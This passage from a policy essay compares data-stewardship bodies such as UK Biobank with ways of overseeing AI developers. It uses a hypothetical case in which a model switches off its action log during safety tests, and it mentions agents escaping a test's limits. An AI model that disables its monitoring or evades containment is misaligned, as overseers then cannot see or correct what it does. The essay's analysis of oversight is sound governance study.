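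Finally, an AI model may try to get past its controls, which a dataset cannot do. UK Biobank is building an output check to stop people from taking files out, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July found their own way past the limits of a test. Even an overseer with the legal power to halt a model would rely on the developer's containment to make the halt effective. None of the data cases offers guidance on this problem.

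### A training run after a failed safety test

Larkfield, an imaginary developer, is ten weeks into a twenty-week training run. It tests the model 200 times, and in six trials the model switches off the log that records its actions. Larkfield's published policy is to stop training after any such result until staff can explain it. The chief executive thinks the test was badly designed and wants to continue, because stopping would cost $4 million a day and a rival is about to launch a new model.

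Suppose first that Larkfield's only overseer is an **advisory panel** of five professors, whom it pays a fee. The panel meets in week 13, hears about the result and recommends pausing the run, but the chief executive continues it. The professors can then only resign in public. UK Biobank's advisers helped end its approvals for insurance companies, but this took 14 months from the first newspaper story, and Larkfield's run has seven weeks left. Unlike MIDATA's ethics council, Larkfield's professors cannot call a meeting of members who could dismiss the board.

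A **contracted assessor** with staff in the building would see the result the same day, long before the panel. It would urge Larkfield to stop, then write a critical report. The contract gives Larkfield 30 days to remove confidential material, so the report would come out in week 16 without the test logs. Larkfield would reply that the test was faulty, readers would have no way to judge whether it was, and training would continue. The mapper who found Dopper's copied water taps also had excellent evidence, but Dopper's map stayed up. The anonymous email to UK Biobank achieved far more because it went to an organisation that could act on it. The assessor's warning would likewise matter most if it reached someone able to stop the run.

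Trustees who elect three of Larkfield's five directors could halt training indirectly. But the chief executive describes the result as "an evaluation anomaly" in a monthly report, and the trustees don't grasp its importance until week 14. They take legal advice, replace two directors and get a vote to halt in week 17, when most of the remaining training is complete. UK Biobank's trustees had full authority over their executives and still heard about the data sale a week late. Trustees who learn in time may also hesitate, as the OpenStreetMap Foundation's directors did when faced with a hundred suspicious memberships. Dismissing a director over six bad trials in 200 would probably feel more drastic than turning away new members.

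If a regulator can order a halt, the same events could end in week 11. The law requires Larkfield to report a failed safety test within 72 hours, and the regulator orders it to stop training until it can explain the result. Larkfield can appeal, but every day of delay now costs it money, so it has a strong incentive to hand over the logs. The closure of UK Biobank's platform supports this prediction, because the charity then accepted expensive security work to reopen it.

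The regulator can still fail. Larkfield might decide that a faulty test doesn't count as a failed one and report nothing, and UK Biobank's experience with annual declarations suggests the omission could go unnoticed for a long time. Larkfield could also have saved a copy of the half-trained model in another country, out of the regulator's reach, much as researchers' old downloads survived the closure of UK Biobank's platform. Or ministers might fear that stopping the run would help a foreign rival, and press the regulator to let it continue. The data cases don't test that last possibility, since no government saw UK Biobank as part of a race.

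The assessor would learn of a safety concern before the regulator, which might not hear of it at all, but only the regulator could act on it. A law could let the assessor take the concern straight to the regulator, without Larkfield's approval and with the evidence intact. The nearest existing arrangement is Transluce's reporting line to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which is less independent than a regulator would be.

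### Training data as a lever

Developers need data as Sidewalk needed land, so an overseer that controlled data might have leverage that most overseers lack. Interest in the idea grew in 2024, partly because limits based on a model's size seemed easy to evade. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) reports that smaller models with the right data can match or beat larger ones. A rule that covered only the largest models would therefore miss a small model trained on, say, detailed laboratory methods for making a virus more infectious.

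Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur made the fullest proposal in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024), which lists five measures they thought policymakers had neglected. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how each measure would fare against an unwilling developer.

| Measure | Who carries it out | If the developer resists |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens, which are random strings planted in dangerous documents | Publishers plant and register them; developers scan for them and drop those documents | It can ignore them, but a model that recites one gives it away |
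| Filtering harmful material out of training data | Developers, under rules that auditors check | It can filter badly, and auditors need access to find out |
| Reporting datasets to a government auditor | Developers and data vendors | It can leave a dataset out |
| Protecting datasets from theft | Developers and data vendors | Little conflict, since it wants to keep its data from rivals |
| Identity checks on customers who buy large datasets | Data vendors | The vendor can refuse to sell, unless the developer finds the data elsewhere |

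Hausenloy and colleagues would start with canary tokens, then add reporting and identity checks, and require filtering and security only if these were not enough. This keeps early costs low. Judged by the data cases, though, identity checks are the most promising of the five measures, because a vendor is in the same position as UK Biobank. It holds something the developer wants and can refuse to hand it over. Canary tokens are more like the code numbers UK Biobank gives each project, which helped to trace stolen files but did not prevent the theft.

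Filtering training data has the most direct effect on what a model learns. If a developer removes every paper on making viruses more infectious and the filtering works, a criminal cannot extract that knowledge from the model, even by stripping out its safety training. That would be valuable for open weights, which nobody can recall. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes early evidence that models can reliably lack knowledge in complex scientific fields, but calls filtering deceptively difficult. It is expensive, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data, which come in hundreds of languages. It is also unclear who would check the filtering. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends data audits but warns that the bodies that write technical standards may lack both the expertise and access to the data.

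The main objection to all of this is that data are easy to copy and hide. A dataset remains just as useful to other developers after one has used it, and a dataset that would fill a library fits on a few hard drives, whereas nobody can hide a frontier data centre that way. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this objection and try to work around it with their measures. UK Biobank and OpenStreetMap suggest that the objection is serious, since neither can do much about copies that have already left its control.

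Developers can also make their own data. A company could have an existing model write millions of practice problems with solutions and train the next model on them, without buying any data. Hausenloy and colleagues considered such synthetic data a poor substitute for human writing in 2024, but expected that it might eventually become the main source. They noted that a model could produce dangerous training data before its developer had added any safeguards. In reinforcement learning, the training material includes the model's own attempts, which vendors don't supply and so can't withhold.

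Withholding a dataset may not keep its contents secret. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers accurate countdowns to the next green light. The official signal timings were on protected government networks, but the company inferred them from where and when its users' cars stopped. This is an anecdote from a participant in an expert workshop, but the method is plausible, and better AI should make it easier to use.

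These objections apply to some data more than others. Open Future (2025), a European think tank, observes that the public web is abundant and every large developer already uses it, while private and restricted data are scarce and give an advantage to whoever gets them. A model that has never seen anything like laboratory results, hospital records or unpublished archives cannot easily generate substitutes for them. Holders of such data have leverage, but mostly over what a model can do in their own field. If every hospital refused to deal with Larkfield, its model would be worse at medicine but no worse at breaking into computers.

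### A trust that bargains with developers

Chan and Bradley (2023) wanted to pool that leverage in a national data trust. Their essay for Cambridge's Bennett Institute, *Reclaiming the digital commons*, summarises a longer paper of the same name, written with Nitarshan Rajkumar (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023). The trust would collect text and images from the internet, user data from companies such as Google and Meta, and material from the BBC and the British Library. Commercial AI developers would have to get their training data from the trust and pay it royalties, which it would pass on to the public and to the groups AI harmed most.

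One of Chan and Bradley's examples is an image generator. Its developer would get high-quality pictures only through the trust, and in return would pay a share of the revenue into a fund for artists. The trust would also check that a developer who claimed to comply had trained only on the trust's data. They admitted that parts of this check were unsolved technical problems.

The trust would have firm control over data that only it held, such as unpublished recordings from the BBC's archive. It would have very little over the public web, which developers had copied long before. To make them pay for data they already had, the government would need to forbid commercial training on any other source, and Chan and Bradley accepted that the trust might need a statute. Under such a statute, compliance would depend mostly on the regulator's power to punish unlicensed training, and developers could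 still move their training abroad. Chan and Bradley cited UK Biobank as a body that enables research while protecting privacy, though at the time it was still sending copies of its data to researchers all over the world.

The trust's income creates another problem. Its royalties would rise with developers' sales, so refusing a large developer on safety grounds would cut payments to artists and others who had come to rely on them. Such dependence can lead to capture. Chan and Bradley designed the trust to share the wealth from AI, and it might do that well, but a body that had to slow down a dangerous developer would need a different source of income.

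### Models that reproduce their training data

Data stewards have a more immediate reason to care about AI models, which is that a model can store some of its training data. In the best-known demonstration, in 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly until it departed from its usual behaviour and began to output training text it had memorised.

The same could happen with health records. A researcher might train a model on data from all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers and publish the weights with a paper. Someone could then give the model the start of a record, such as that of a 71-year-old woman with a rare blood disorder, and have it fill in the rest. The result would often be a guess, but for an unusual patient it might be her actual record. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that people could use trained weights to recover volunteers' data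 in this way, and it wanted an urgent review of the risk.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to share a trained model unless it could retrieve volunteers' records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise serve as a substitute for the data. Sharing a model that could do any of these things counts as giving away the data, which the access agreement forbids. The rule also covers models that generate realistic records of imaginary volunteers. The OpenStreetMap Foundation makes a similar distinction for models trained on its map.

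The weakness is that researchers decide for themselves whether their model could reveal a record. Many could not be sure, because showing that a model will never reveal any record is much harder than finding one that it does reveal. UK Biobank's planned output check may not help much either, because a model's weights are a long list of numbers with no visible connection to any person.

Since at least May 2026, UK LLC, a secure platform for data from long-running British population studies, has not let any AI model leave the platform, whatever its type or purpose, because it believes that model weights may contain details about participants. Researchers can share their code with others on the platform, but they cannot test a model on patients elsewhere or use it in a clinic, so some useful models will probably never reach patients. NHS England imposed a similar condition on Foresight.

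A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept such terms for its main model, because it would have to leave a system that cost billions on a steward's computers. It might accept them for a small medical model, and the steward rather than the developer would then have custody of the weights.
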